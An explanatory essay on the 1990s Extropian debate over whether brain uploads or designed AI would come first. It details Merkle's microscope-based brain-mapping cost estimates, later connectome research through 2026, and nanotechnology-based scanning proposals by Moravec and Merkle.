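# Uploads or designed AI first: the 1990s debate among Extropians and nanotechnology enthusiasts

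## What were uploads, designed AI and nanotechnology in this debate, and who took part?

In the 1990s a small circle of technologists and futurists argued over whether the first superhuman minds would be copies of human brains running on computers or artificial intelligence that engineers had built from scratch. They expected this to determine how fast such minds would improve and whose values they would hold.

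Most people in the debate were Extropians, nanotechnology enthusiasts, or both. The Extropians wanted to use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of human intelligence. The nanotechnology enthusiasts expected machines the size of large molecules to remake manufacturing and medicine. Both groups generally assumed that a mind can run on something other than a living brain. Critics such as the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had argued against thinking machines, but they had not persuaded most of the people debating uploads and AI.

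### The routes to a superhuman mind

An upload is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. To make one, technicians would record the brain's structure, down to the nerve cells and their connections, and turn the record into a program. In a destructive scan, they would take a preserved brain apart to record it. The alternative was gradual replacement, in which surgeons would replace living brain tissue with artificial equivalents piece by piece while the patient stayed conscious.

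Uploading was attractive because it seemed to need little theory. To run a 1980s video game on a modern computer, a programmer has to know exactly how the old machine's chip behaved, but doesn't need to know anything about the game. Uploading would work the same way, with nerve cells in place of the chip. A 2008 report from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, uses the idea's later name, whole brain emulation, and has a section headed "Little need for whole-system understanding".

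Uploading would still require some understanding of the brain. In a July 2000 exchange on the Extropians' email list, *Re: No AI for Nano/No Nano for copyloads*, one member objected that the shapes and positions of neurons are useless to anyone who does not know how neurons operate and change over time. Another answered that thirty to fifty years of research would probably supply that knowledge.

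Designed AI is machine intelligence that people engineer without copying any individual brain. It requires the most understanding of all the routes, since programmers must know what learning or planning consists of well enough to write it down. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the list's most active members, hoped to reduce how much they needed to understand with what he called a seed AI, a program built to improve its own design repeatedly. Programmers would need to understand only enough to write a first version that could take over the design work.

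Programmers would create evolved AI by breeding programs. They would test a varied population, copy the most successful programs with small changes, and repeat the cycle over many generations. They would need a good test and a great deal of computing power, but no theory of how the winning program works, and the resulting mind might be as hard to understand as a brain.

Intelligence amplification, or IA, means raising the ability of living human brains by surgery, drugs or computer links. In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) judged IA very likely a much easier route than pure AI, because it starts from a mind that already works. He used "Singularity" to mean the point at which superhuman minds make the future hard to predict. He thought that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written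 intelligence test. More ambitious forms of IA require more understanding of the brain. Vinge thought a direct link into the brain carrying 100 bits per second would be of great use to stroke victims, and surgeons might not have to choose the target neurons very precisely. Tapping the optic nerve at about a million bits per second would require knowledge of the fine structure of vision that nobody had.

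Vinge's essay, which he first presented at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored in March 1993, was the best-known statement of how superhuman intelligence might arise. He listed four ways:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent
- large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users
- links between people and computers so intimate that the users themselves count as superhuman
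- biological improvement of the natural human intellect

Vinge's list does not include copying a brain, and its first item covers both designed and evolved AI, so the choice between uploads and designed AI that the Extropians debated later in the decade is not among his options. He grouped networks and interfaces together under IA. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based these dates on the steady growth of computer hardware, on which three of his four routes depended. Uploading also depended on hardware, as well as on some means of reading a brain, and nanotechnology promised both.

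### Drexler's assembler

In the early 1990s nobody knew how much computing power a human-level mind would need. Vinge reported that at a workshop held by the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation in August 1992, most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest machines of the day were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, in which case those machines might fall short by a factor of as much as ten billion. Anyone who took this last possibility seriously had reason to want a different kind of computer.

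In the popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed that people would learn to build things by placing individual molecules under precise control. A machine called an assembler would do the placing. Freitas and Merkle, in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote his description of it as a box supporting a stubby robot arm a hundred atoms long. A device behind the box reads a tape whose instructions move the arm and change the tool at its tip. Conveyors bring in molecules, some to power the motors and others as building material. The arm then adds atoms, singly or in groups, to an unfinished structure, and chemical reactions bond them in place on contact. Drexler pointed to enzymes as a guide to speed, the fastest of which process almost a million molecules per second.

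One arm that small would take far too long to make anything large enough to see. Drexler proposed that assemblers could build more assemblers. If every machine copies itself once per round, one machine becomes about a billion after thirty rounds. Enthusiasts' claims about cheap and abundant molecular machinery all depended on this ability to self-replicate.

The Foresight Institute's *Part I*, an introduction from the organisation that Drexler co-founded to promote the field, notes that he had named it "molecular nanotechnology" by the time of his technical book *Nanosystems* in 1992. By its account, he also replaced the swarms of cooperating assemblers with a desktop apparatus about the size of a microwave oven, which would turn pure industrial chemicals into finished products. No one has built Drexler's assembler. Chemists and materials scientists use the word "nanotechnology" for much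 else. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, points out that carbon nanotubes and scanning tunnelling microscopes count as nanotechnology in the broad sense, but neither allows anyone to manufacture large objects under program control.

Assemblers mattered to the argument about minds partly because they would make extremely dense computers. *Cell Repair Technology* (Wowk 1988), an article for the magazine *Cryonics*, opened with Drexler's remark that about 1,000 Motorola 68000 processors, the chip used in the original Apple Macintosh, might fit into the volume of a bacterial cell. Such computers would help both uploads and designed AI, but some on the list thought uploads needed them more. In the July 2000 exchange, one member cited a calculation that simulating a brain at the level of its neurons would take more computing power than a world without nanotechnology could supply.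 The reply was that researchers who understood the neurons could discard most of the detail and run something far simpler.

The other benefit was a way to read the brain, which enthusiasts could derive from an idea about medicine. *Molecular Technology and Cell Repair Machines* (Drexler, 1985), a talk at a life-extension festival at Lake Tahoe, had described tiny devices that would repair cells from within and so keep people in perfect health indefinitely. A machine that repairs a cell molecule by molecule must first find out where the molecules are. Enthusiasts reasoned that enough of these machines, sent through a brain, could produce a scan by reporting what they found. Designed AI had no such use for assemblers, because a program written from scratch needs no brain to copy.

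### The Extropians and their circle

Cell repair also explains why so many of these people knew each other through cryonics, which means preserving the bodies or heads of the legally dead at very low temperature in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Wowk argued that mature nanotechnology could reverse severe freezing injury, and even the destruction of every tissue except the brain. Anyone who accepted that had a practical reason to ask whether a frozen brain still held the person, and anyone planning a destructive scan would have to ask the same question.

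The Extropian movement developed alongside this world. According to Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed*, the movement's magazine, *Extropy*, first appeared in August or September 1988 in just 50 copies, edited by Max More and T. O. Morrow. It covered life extension, machine intelligence, space, uploading and alternative social systems. An email list followed in 1991, the first conference in 1994 and a website in 1996. The website absorbed the paper magazine the next year. *The Subculture*, a later history, says the Extropy Institute was founded in 1990 and describes a community that grew from a few dozen people to a couple of hundred.

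*The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) defined extropy as a measure of intelligence, information, energy, vitality and other good qualities, and Extropianism as the philosophy that seeks to increase it. Extropian politics were strongly libertarian. *The Origin of Tech Species* (Keep and Douglas), a hostile account, describes the group as "extremely hostile to the State", and to taxes above all. It lists the subjects that most interested members, including cryonics, cryptography, digital cash, nanotechnology, AI and uploading. Prisco, who is more sympathetic, met More through the list in the late 1990s. In *A conversation with Max More*, he remembers loving the optimism of the time but finding its projected dates unrealistic.

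Eight people matter most in what follows.

- Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described uploading in detail but did not expect it to come first. He later wrote on the website Edge that simulations of nervous systems would improve, though "not rapidly enough to win the race".
- Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist and one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, worked on nanotechnology and cryonics, and in 1989 wrote a report on mapping a human brain.
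- Robin Hanson, an AI researcher who retrained as an economist, asked in 1994 what would happen if uploads came first.
- Vernor Vinge supplied the idea of the Singularity that the others argued over.
- Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, wrote on how soon superhuman AI might arrive and later founded the Future of Humanity Institute.
- Eliezer Yudkowsky, self-taught and still a teenager for most of the period, wanted to build a seed AI as soon as possible.
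- Eugene Leitl, a chemist in Munich, was one of the list's most persistent writers on brain simulation and evolved AI.
- "den Otter" was a pseudonym, unusual on a list where most people used their real names. den Otter (1998), in a post of 8 December, held that superintelligence might be fully artificial, an enhanced human or a hybrid, and that the rational course was to upload oneself and become it.

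The two groups had been in contact from the start. Moravec reviewed *Engines of Creation* for *Technology Review* within months of its publication (*Book Review*, 1986). In *My Critique Of Drexler*, Hanson criticises Drexler but also calls him one of his heroes and an inspiration for his own work on uploads. *A double feature on the extropians*, a retrospective on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts Drexler and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky among the prominent Extropians.

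### The surviving record

Books and essays preserve the considered positions. The main evidence for what members said to each other is the archive of the email list, which has a large gap at the beginning. Leitl asked in August 1996 whether a web archive existed. More (1996) replied in *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?* that there was none for the list's first five years and that the current one had started a couple of weeks earlier.

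The gap was partly deliberate. Three years later another member, Harvey Newstrom, recalled that the early list had admitted only paying members and had forbidden them to copy messages to anyone else. He also believed that nobody had kept the early messages. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. More (1999) replied under the same subject line that he had practically all of the list since it began in 1991 or 1992, and that he believed at least a couple of other people did too. So the early messages were still in private hands in 1999, but outsiders could not read them.

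This limits what anyone can now claim about the debate. Vinge's and Hanson's essays both came out before the public archive begins, so most of the list's first reactions to them are unavailable. The archive covers 1998 and 1999 far better, with whole exchanges under names and dates, and *an interactive version of the extropians mailing list* now makes them easy to search. But these are quick replies by whoever had time to write, and they may not represent the couple of hundred people who called themselves Extropians.

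The main texts, in order of date:

- 1986: Drexler, *Engines of Creation*
- 1988: Moravec, *Mind Children*
- 1989: Merkle, *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures*
- 1992: Drexler, *Nanosystems*
- 1993: Vinge, *Technological Singularity*
- 1994: Hanson, *If Uploads Come First*, in *Extropy*
- 1998: Bostrom, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*
- 1998: a discussion of Vinge's Singularity among invited writers, which Hanson organised for the online edition of *Extropy*
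- December 1998: exchanges on the list about what the Singularity is and what would cause it, including the post by den Otter
- 1999: Moravec, *Robot*
- 1999: further exchanges on the list between Yudkowsky, den Otter and others over uploads and AI

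## Could a human brain be mapped with microscopes alone?

Making an upload would first require a detailed record of a brain. In *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures* (November 1989), Ralph Merkle, then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, worked out what it would take to get one with microscopes. He concluded that about one billion dollars, specially designed computers and the technology expected in ten to twenty years would be enough to determine the structure of a whole human brain.

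He deliberately left nanotechnology out of his plan, including the scanning by molecular machines that other enthusiasts hoped for. He thought molecular computers were "almost certainly feasible in the future", but nobody had demonstrated one, and he wanted a forecast that relied only on steady improvements to existing machines.

Merkle expected brain maps to help medicine and thought they might also be a shortcut to AI. Decades of research had brought computers no closer to common sense, he wrote, and the experts could not say how much longer it would take. He quoted Marvin Minsky's view that it might take 500 years or might be just around the corner. Merkle was sure that engineers would succeed eventually, because evolution already had. But if evolution took 100 million years, people working a hundred thousand times faster would still need a thousand years. Studying a working brain might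 be quicker than rediscovering the principles of intelligence.

This argument shows only that designing AI might take a very long time. To show that mapping a brain would be faster, Merkle also needed an estimate for mapping, which he could make because the size of a brain and the price of a microscope are known. He expected brain maps to influence AI designers, as studies of the retina had already influenced computer vision, but he was not proposing uploads here.

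### Slicing, staining and photographing the brain

Merkle started from the thinnest nerve fibres, which are about 0.1 microns (0.0001 millimetres) across. If a stain darkens a fibre's outer membrane, the fibre looks like a small circle in cross-section. He reckoned that software could recognise the circle reliably if the microscope could resolve a line 10 nanometres wide, a tenth of the fibre's width. A human brain of 1,350 cubic centimetres contains about 1.3 × 10²¹ cubes of that width, called voxels, and their number determines most of the costs in his plan.

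Technicians would embed the brain in a hard material and cut it into about 70,000 sections, each 1 micron thick and roughly 14 by 18 centimetres. The largest sections of that thickness at the time measured 12 by 16 millimetres. Merkle thought nobody had made bigger ones because nobody had wanted them. In case a large block bent under the knife, he suggested a cutter built like a delicatessen's meat slicer, with a flat plate to support the block.

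Anatomists usually cut their sections ten times thinner than this, because overlapping detail in a thick section is hard to make out by eye. But thin sections tear and buckle, and there would have been ten times as many of them. Merkle instead proposed a method borrowed from hospital scanners, in which the microscope would photograph each section from about 300 angles and a computer would combine the pictures into a three-dimensional view of the inside. Four groups had already done this with electron microscopes.

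The images also needed the right stain. Osmium tetroxide sticks to the fatty membranes around cells, which brings out their outlines. Merkle pointed out that anatomists had chosen their stains to suit human eyes, which cope well with rich detail, while software does better with plain outlines. One laboratory had accidentally stained zebrafish tissue so that the space between the cells was uniformly dark and the cells stayed blank. This was what a tracing program needed, though an anatomist would have called it a bad stain, and nobody managed to reproduce it. Merkle also suggested that a dozen or so stains of different colours might let researchers colour-code individual neurons.

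He worked out the number of microscopes by counting electrons. An electron microscope measures how dark a voxel is by counting the electrons that pass through it. Because that count is subject to random error, measuring darkness to one part in 128 takes about 128², or 16,000, electrons per voxel. Photographing from many angles triples that to 48,000. The whole brain would take 6.2 × 10²⁵ electrons, and delivering them in three years would require a combined beam current of a tenth of an ampere. A thousand microscopes could supply that current if each ran at 0.1 milliamperes, the maximum for instruments then on sale.

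Each microscope would have 2.4 milliseconds to photograph a square 100 microns wide. No mechanical stage could stop and start that quickly. Merkle proposed mounting the sections on a disc that would rotate continuously under the microscope. Magnetic coils would move the beam along with the section to keep the picture from blurring.

### Tracing the cells and paying for the computers

The raw images would fill about 10²² bits, which Merkle thought was probably more than anyone could store within his twenty years. His computers would therefore analyse the images as they arrived and keep only what he called a "stick figure" of each neuron. This would record the neuron's type, its branches and its synapses (the junctions where it passes signals to other neurons). At 100 bits for each of 10¹⁵ synapses, the finished map would take up 10¹⁷ bits and fit on optical tape that was already for sale.

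Tracing the cells was the least certain step. By 1989 no program had reconstructed neural tissue without human help. One at Columbia University could follow a cell's outline through several sections, but someone had to watch it. Merkle was optimistic because another program had reconstructed a network of capillaries automatically, and because tissue images contain only 20 or 30 types of object. He also argued that software must eventually be able to do the job, since human researchers already did it, though he admitted that "eventually" could mean a few years or a few centuries.

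Merkle estimated that the computing would take 1,000 operations per voxel to combine the pictures taken from different angles, and raised this to 10,000 to include recognising the neurons. The fastest specialised chip he could find cost $406 and performed 320 million operations per second. Processing a brain in three years would take about 430 million of these chips, which would cost $340 billion with supporting hardware. He then assumed that computing would continue to become a hundred times cheaper every decade.

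| Item | Quantity | Merkle's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting and handling sections | 70,000 | $7 million |
| Electron microscopes | 1,000 | $500 million |
| Camera chips and digital converters | 270,000 converters | $62 million |
| Storage for the finished map | 10¹⁷ bits | up to $200 million |
| Computing at 1989 prices | 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations | $340 billion |
| Computing ten years later | the same | $3.4 billion |
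| Computing twenty years later | the same | $34 million |

By these figures, ten years would not have been enough, because computing alone would still have cost more than three times the whole budget. Everything else adds up to about $770 million at 1989 prices, which leaves about $230 million for computers. If computing costs fell a hundredfold per decade, they would reach that level after about sixteen years, around 2005.

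### What the map would leave out

Merkle promised a map of the brain's structure. He wrote that a proper treatment of how neurons function would easily double the length of his report. To build a working model from the map, he noted, modellers would also need to know how each synapse behaves electrically, which stretches of a neuron's membrane can fire, and what effects neuropeptides have. These signalling chemicals change how a neuron responds over minutes or hours.

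Merkle hoped that microscopes and stains would reveal much of this. Most synapses in the cerebral cortex are one of two visibly different types, and in every case studied by then, one type excited the receiving neuron and the other inhibited it. Researchers had seen differences between the synapses of trained and untrained sea snails. The poison tetrodotoxin binds to the channels that allow a membrane to fire, so a dyed version could show where those channels are. But he had not considered whether researchers could use many such stains on the same tissue.

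In *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*, Yudkowsky (1999) conceded that he had been citing the report as a forecast of uploading when it described "just getting a detailed wiring diagram".

The missing information matters because two brains with the same wiring could behave differently. If a map shows that neuron A connects to neuron B through fifty synapses, a modeller still has to know whether A excites or quiets B, and by how much. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) says that electron microscope images contain little information about which chemicals a synapse releases, which receptors detect them, or which ion channels a neuron has. These details help determine how strong a synapse is and how readily a neuron fires, and they distinguish types of neuron that can look alike.

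Some signals do not travel along the wiring. The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons and more than 300 neuropeptides, many of which act on cells that have no synapse with the neuron that released them. Experimenters have stimulated the worm's neurons with light and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the signals often took different routes from those predicted from the anatomy.

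They reserve "emulation" for a model that produces the right behaviour through the same internal causes as the original brain. A simulation only has to match the behaviour. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up. An emulation would remember the event, or report that it had no such memory. An upload in the Extropians' sense would have to be an emulation.

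### What researchers had mapped by 2026

A map of the neurons in all or part of a brain and their connections is now called a connectome. The first complete one was the reconstruction of *C. elegans* that Merkle described as the most dramatic work of its kind, and it took fifteen years. The team's computer had 64 kilobytes of memory, which was too little for the task, so they traced the neurons on printed photographs with coloured pens. They combined sections from five animals, so the result does not describe any individual worm. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost at about $16,500 per neuron.

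Merkle's next target was a cube of brain tissue 100 microns on a side, which he expected software to reconstruct without human help in perhaps a decade. In 2019, twenty years after he had expected this, a team reconstructed a piece of mouse cortex about half that size and still needed 4,000 hours of human work.

He had also recommended the fruit fly as a small project that researchers should start immediately. In 2018 a team photographed the whole brain of an adult fly and traced 120 neurons, which took an average of 11.2 hours each. In 2020 another group used automatic tracing on more than 22,000 neurons from part of a different fly's brain, and people spent an estimated 50 to 100 years of combined working time correcting the results. In 2024 researchers published a complete connectome of the brain photographed in 2018. It covers about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses, but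 better software meant that it took only 33 person-years to correct. Researchers have since mapped the brain and nerve cord together in single animals, so modellers can follow a path from a sense organ to a leg muscle.

The largest dense reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue that Zanichelli and colleagues list is a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, published in 2025. It is about 0.2% of the mouse's brain and contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The team also recorded activity from about 75,000 neurons while the mouse was alive, so researchers can compare the cells' activity with their connections. Software counted the synapses, and people have checked little of the tracing. By January 2025 they had corrected just over 1,700 axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output. Another team has imaged a cubic millimetre of human cortex, less than a millionth of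 the brain, and fully corrected 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

The twenty years in Merkle's forecast ended in 2009, when the worm was still the only animal with a complete connectome. His forecast for computing was much more accurate than his forecast for tracing. A single modern graphics processor can perform at least 10¹⁴ operations per second. At Merkle's 10,000 operations per voxel, about 1,400 of these processors could analyze images of a whole human brain in three years. But he budgeted nothing for people to correct the software's mistakes, and that became one of the main costs.

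### From a cubic millimetre to a whole brain

The mouse results make it possible to check Merkle's figures for data. At his resolution of 10 nanometres, the calculation is:

- A cubic millimetre is 100,000 voxels long, wide and deep, which makes 10¹⁵ voxels.
- At two bytes per voxel, its images take up 2 × 10¹⁵ bytes, or two petabytes. The mouse project produced more than one petabyte.
- A human brain has a volume of about 1.35 million cubic millimetres. Its images would take up 2.7 × 10²¹ bytes, or 2.7 zettabytes.

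Zanichelli and colleagues give a range of 2 to 2.8 zettabytes. Merkle's estimate of 10²² bits, about 1.25 zettabytes, is lower mainly because he allowed seven bits instead of sixteen for the darkness of each voxel. Recent compression methods can shrink such images by a factor of up to 128, which would reduce the total to about 21 exabytes. Merkle's plan avoided the storage problem by discarding the images along the way, but that works only if the software traces every cell correctly the first time.

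Merkle's assumption about microscope speed looks more optimistic. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated what it would take to map a mouse brain. According to Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, the imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years. A mouse brain has a volume of roughly 500 cubic millimetres, so each microscope would cover about 5 cubic millimetres a year, compared with the 450 or so that Merkle's plan required. At Wellcome's pace, imaging a human brain in five years would take about 54,000 microscopes.

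Wellcome estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million, and that having people correct the tracing would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues say that for volumes of about a cubic millimetre, better software has since brought the cost of correction down to roughly the cost of imaging. Nobody has yet tested this on a whole mammalian brain. The largest projects under way aim for 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of a mouse brain.

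The cost per neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary from the same project, shows it heading towards $1 by 2030 and gives budgets of $1 billion for a mouse connectome and $100 billion for a human one. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so mapping one on Merkle's budget of $1 billion would require a cost of about one cent per neuron, or three cents after allowing for inflation since 1989.

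New methods might bring that closer. In expansion microscopy, researchers make the tissue swell until a light microscope can resolve its synapses, and the process preserves many of the molecules that electron microscopy misses. In 2025 one group used it to image a million cubic micrometres of mouse cortex, the size of Merkle's cube, in 6.5 hours. Another group gave neurons different combinations of 18 proteins, so that software could recognise two distant fragments as parts of the same cell. This technique, which closely resembles the colour-coding Merkle had suggested, made automatic tracing eight times more accurate.

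### Do models built from connectomes behave like animals?

Researchers have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986, but they still cannot reproduce all of its behaviour. The OpenWorm project, started by volunteers and scientists in 2011, has a simulated worm that crawls but does not yet learn or find its way by smell or temperature. A 2024 model reproduces the worm's zigzag movement. According to *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a leading worm simulation includes only 136 of the 302 neurons. Sceptics usually complain that there is still no convincing digital worm, according to an essay on the website of the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025.

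The worm is good evidence that a wiring diagram is not enough, but weaker evidence against emulation in general, because modellers have never had the other measurements they need. Nobody has recorded more than about half of the worm's neurons at once. With so little data on neural activity, many different combinations of connection strengths and thresholds fit equally well.

Models of the fly have done better. In 2024 Shiu and colleagues turned the connectome into a simulation of more than 127,000 neurons. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses the total, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. The team adjusted only one number, the overall strength of the synapses, using what they already knew about how flies respond to sugar. They then used the model to predict which neurons matter for feeding and grooming, and experiments agreed with 91% of the 164 predictions. This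 is striking for such a crude model, but the circuits for feeding and grooming are among the best understood in the fly. Unlike a living brain, the simulated one was also silent unless someone stimulated it.

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues ran a harder test in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026). They built a network of 172,433 neurons from a female fly's brain and nerve cord, kept the settings of the 2024 model, and did not train it. They chose 15 pathways whose behavioural role biologists already knew, and wrote down the criteria for success beforehand. They also ran each test on a scrambled network in which every neuron kept its number of connections but had different partners. Seven of the 15 pathways passed.

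The failures show what was missing from the map. In a real fly, a large neuron called the giant fibre triggers an escape jump, partly through direct electrical contact with the neuron that drives the jump. The connectome does not include such electrical synapses, and in the model the signal stopped there until the researchers added the connection by hand. Some steering neurons had an effect only when the researchers added constant background activity, because in the animal these neurons work partly by suppressing others that are already firing.

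The model also simulated smell incorrectly. In a living fly, an odour activates 5 to 10% of the cells in a region involved in learning. In the model it activated 68%, and the activity continued after the odour had gone. Software had predicted from the images which chemical each neuron releases, and its prediction was wrong for a neuron that normally keeps this region quiet, so in the model that neuron excited its neighbours. To correct the overall activity, the researchers had to reduce the strength of one class of synapse to 15% of its original value, a change they could not have worked out from the wiring diagram.

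Minnick and colleagues then connected the network to a simulated body and placed it in arenas with walls and sources of odour. The fly reached 95% of the sources. With scrambled wiring it reached 18%, and when the researchers replayed its leg commands with its senses switched off, it reached 2%. The exact wiring therefore matters for finding odours. But the researchers had written the rule that converted leg-neuron firing into steps, so the network did not have to coordinate six legs. That rule also made the simulated fly turn away from the side with the stronger leg signals, while a real fly turns towards it.

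Other researchers do train their models. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) built the fly's connectome into a controller for a simulated body. Training can make a model walk well, but it can also hide gaps in the map, because the model can compensate for them by learning methods the animal does not use.

Nobody has a connectome for a whole mammalian brain. The Blue Brain Project, which began in 2005, simulated 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex in great detail, but it had to estimate most of their connections from the shapes and positions of the cells. Teams have also run simplified simulations close to the size of a human brain on large computers, which shows that the hardware is nearly powerful enough, but not that the simulated neurons behave like those in anyone's brain.

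*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* predicts that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within a decade, for a few hundred million dollars. The document is partly an appeal to donors, so its timeline may be optimistic. The Allen Institute, a neuroscience research organisation, suggests in *How far are we from a human brain simulation* that human brain emulation is "likely a few decades away".

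More microscopes would also not remove the physical limits on recording living neurons. Researchers can slice a dead brain as thoroughly as they like, but to record single neurons in a living one they mostly depend on light, which scatters within about 1.5 millimetres of the surface. They have no foreseeable way to record every neuron in a mouse, let alone a person. Anyone emulating a human brain would therefore have to infer what most of its neurons do from their structure and chemistry, as Merkle hoped stains would allow. Nobody can yet do that reliably, even for the worm.

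## What would nanotechnology add to brain scanning?

Merkle's microscopes would have recorded the shape of a brain's wiring, but little of its chemistry and none of its activity. People who expected nanotechnology proposed two ways to get the missing information. One was to measure each piece of a living brain as it worked, then replace that piece. The other was to preserve the brain after death and identify every molecule in it.

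### Moravec's robot surgeon

Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, retold an operation he had described in his book *Mind Children* the year before. The patient lies awake beside a computer that is powerful enough to run a human mind but has no program yet. A robot surgeon opens the skull, rests a hand covered in microscopic instruments on the brain, and works downwards in layers:

1. The instruments make a three-dimensional chemical map of the top layer and pick up the pulses passing among its neurons.
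2. The surgeon combines these measurements with a thorough knowledge of how human brains are built, and writes a program that models the layer.
3. The computer runs the program on copies of the signals that the real tissue is receiving. Surgeon and patient compare the two outputs, and the surgeon adjusts the program until they match almost perfectly.
4. The patient presses a button. While it is down, electrodes in the hand override the tissue and send the program's output to the rest of the brain.
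5. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue and starts on the next layer.

Eventually the skull is empty. The surgeon lifts its hand, the body dies, and after a moment of darkness the patient wakes up in an artificial body.

Comparing the outputs is meant to prove that the program does the same job as the tissue, a check nobody can make on a dead brain. People who model worm and fly nervous systems have to guess how strongly one neuron affects another, while Moravec's surgeon could correct each guess against the living cells. But the check would cover only the signals that passed through during the operation. If a layer held part of a childhood memory, the program could match the layer's output for an hour without that memory being recalled, and the tissue would be gone by the time anyone noticed an error. Moravec did not say how long the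 comparison should last.

The button is meant to reassure the patient, who should feel no difference. It adds little as a test, because the rest of the brain, including the parts that produce the patient's report, receives the same signals whether the button is up or down. A patient whose experience had somehow dimmed would still report no change.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, imagines replacing a brain bit by bit with parts that behave exactly like the originals. If the patient lost consciousness in the process, it would have to vanish when one tiny part was swapped, or fade while the patient went on behaving normally and insisting that all was well. Chalmers finds both hard to believe and concludes that a complete upload would probably be conscious. His argument assumes that a computer can reproduce what neurons do, and it will not persuade anyone who already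 believes that only living tissue can be conscious.

The surgery seemed daunting even to sympathisers. The arteries that feed the outer brain run across its surface, so a surgeon who started there would have to keep the deeper layers alive without them. In *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure*, Strout (1994) described the robot as having billions of nanometre-scale fingers that would close blood vessels as they peeled away the cells. He called it a neat idea but said its complications "boggle the mind".

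### Replacement from inside the skull

Chalmers describes another form of gradual replacement, without a surgeon, in which tiny machines enter the brain and each attaches itself to a single neuron. Each machine learns how its neuron behaves and what it connects to, then takes over its role, and may send the processing by radio to an outside computer. It then moves on to another neuron.

Leitl (1999), in *The race between Nanotechnology and AI*, put the number of machines at between a million and a billion. Each machine would therefore handle between 86 and 86,000 of the brain's 86 billion neurons. If a machine took an hour per neuron, a billion machines would finish in under four days and a million would need about ten years. The hour is only an illustration, since nobody knows how long a machine would take to learn a neuron's behaviour well enough to replace it.

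Leitl was answering John Clark, another member of the Extropians' list, who thought uploading would be "pretty straightforward" once nanotechnology existed. Leitl expected the procedure to be hard for people but trivial for a superhuman AI, which would probably have no interest in doing it for them.

Merkle (1994) had already considered some of the practical difficulties in his work on repairing frozen brains, where he compared machines that would work inside the brain with machines that would work on it from outside. The internal machines would have to travel through the blood vessels, cut their way into position, communicate, receive power, and fit into the available space without overheating the brain. He thought future engineers could manage all this, but he found the external method much easier to analyse. Machines carrying out a gradual replacement would also have to work while the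 brain was still thinking, whereas Merkle's patients were frozen.

### Taking a preserved brain apart

Merkle wanted to find out whether cryonics could work at all, so he chose the simplest and most powerful method he could think of, without claiming that anyone would use it. He published the first version in *Cryonics* magazine in October 1989, a month before his report on microscopes. Fahy (1991), in *Molecular Repair of the Brain*, called it "impressive and seminal" at the start of a long critique.

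In Merkle's method, the brain stays frozen while machines crack it into halves, then quarters, and so on until the pieces are tiny. Mechanical arms in eight sizes, from a metre long down to 100 nanometres, pass the pieces along. As other machines take each piece apart, instruments scan the newly exposed surfaces and record the type, position and orientation of every molecule. A computer then works out what the healthy brain must have looked like, and the machines rebuild it.

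He estimated how many machines this would take:

- A brain contains about 1.2 × 10²¹ protein molecules and 2 × 10²³ lipids, the fatty molecules that make up cell membranes.
- A living cell builds a protein in about ten seconds. Merkle allowed ten times as long to analyse, repair and move each one, and one second for each lipid.
- The total is 3.2 × 10²³ seconds of work for a single machine.
- To finish in 10⁸ seconds, a little over three years, would take 3.2 × 10¹⁵ machines.

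Each machine would be much smaller than a bacterium, so all of them together would weigh between 5 and 53 grams. Merkle pointed out that even if this estimate were too low by a factor of ten thousand, the resulting half tonne of machines could still do the job from outside the skull. That holds only if the machines are nearly free, which depends on self-copying assemblers.

To make an upload, technicians would need the record but not the rebuilding. In "Uploading", a 1993 essay for *Extropy* that More and Vita-More (2013) reprinted in *The Transhumanist Reader*, Merkle argued that a computer can model a brain because the brain is a material object, physical laws describe how material objects behave, and a computer can model those laws. The only known ways of getting enough detail would destroy the brain, so he suggested waiting until the person was legally dead. Cryonics could preserve anyone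 who died before the technology was ready.

He then asked how many bits the record would need:

| Level of detail | Merkle's reasoning | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Every atom | 10²⁶ atoms at about 100 bits each | 10²⁸ |
| Every synapse | 10¹⁵ synapses at about 100 bits each | 10¹⁷ |
| Long-term memory alone | two bits a second for a lifetime | 10⁹ |

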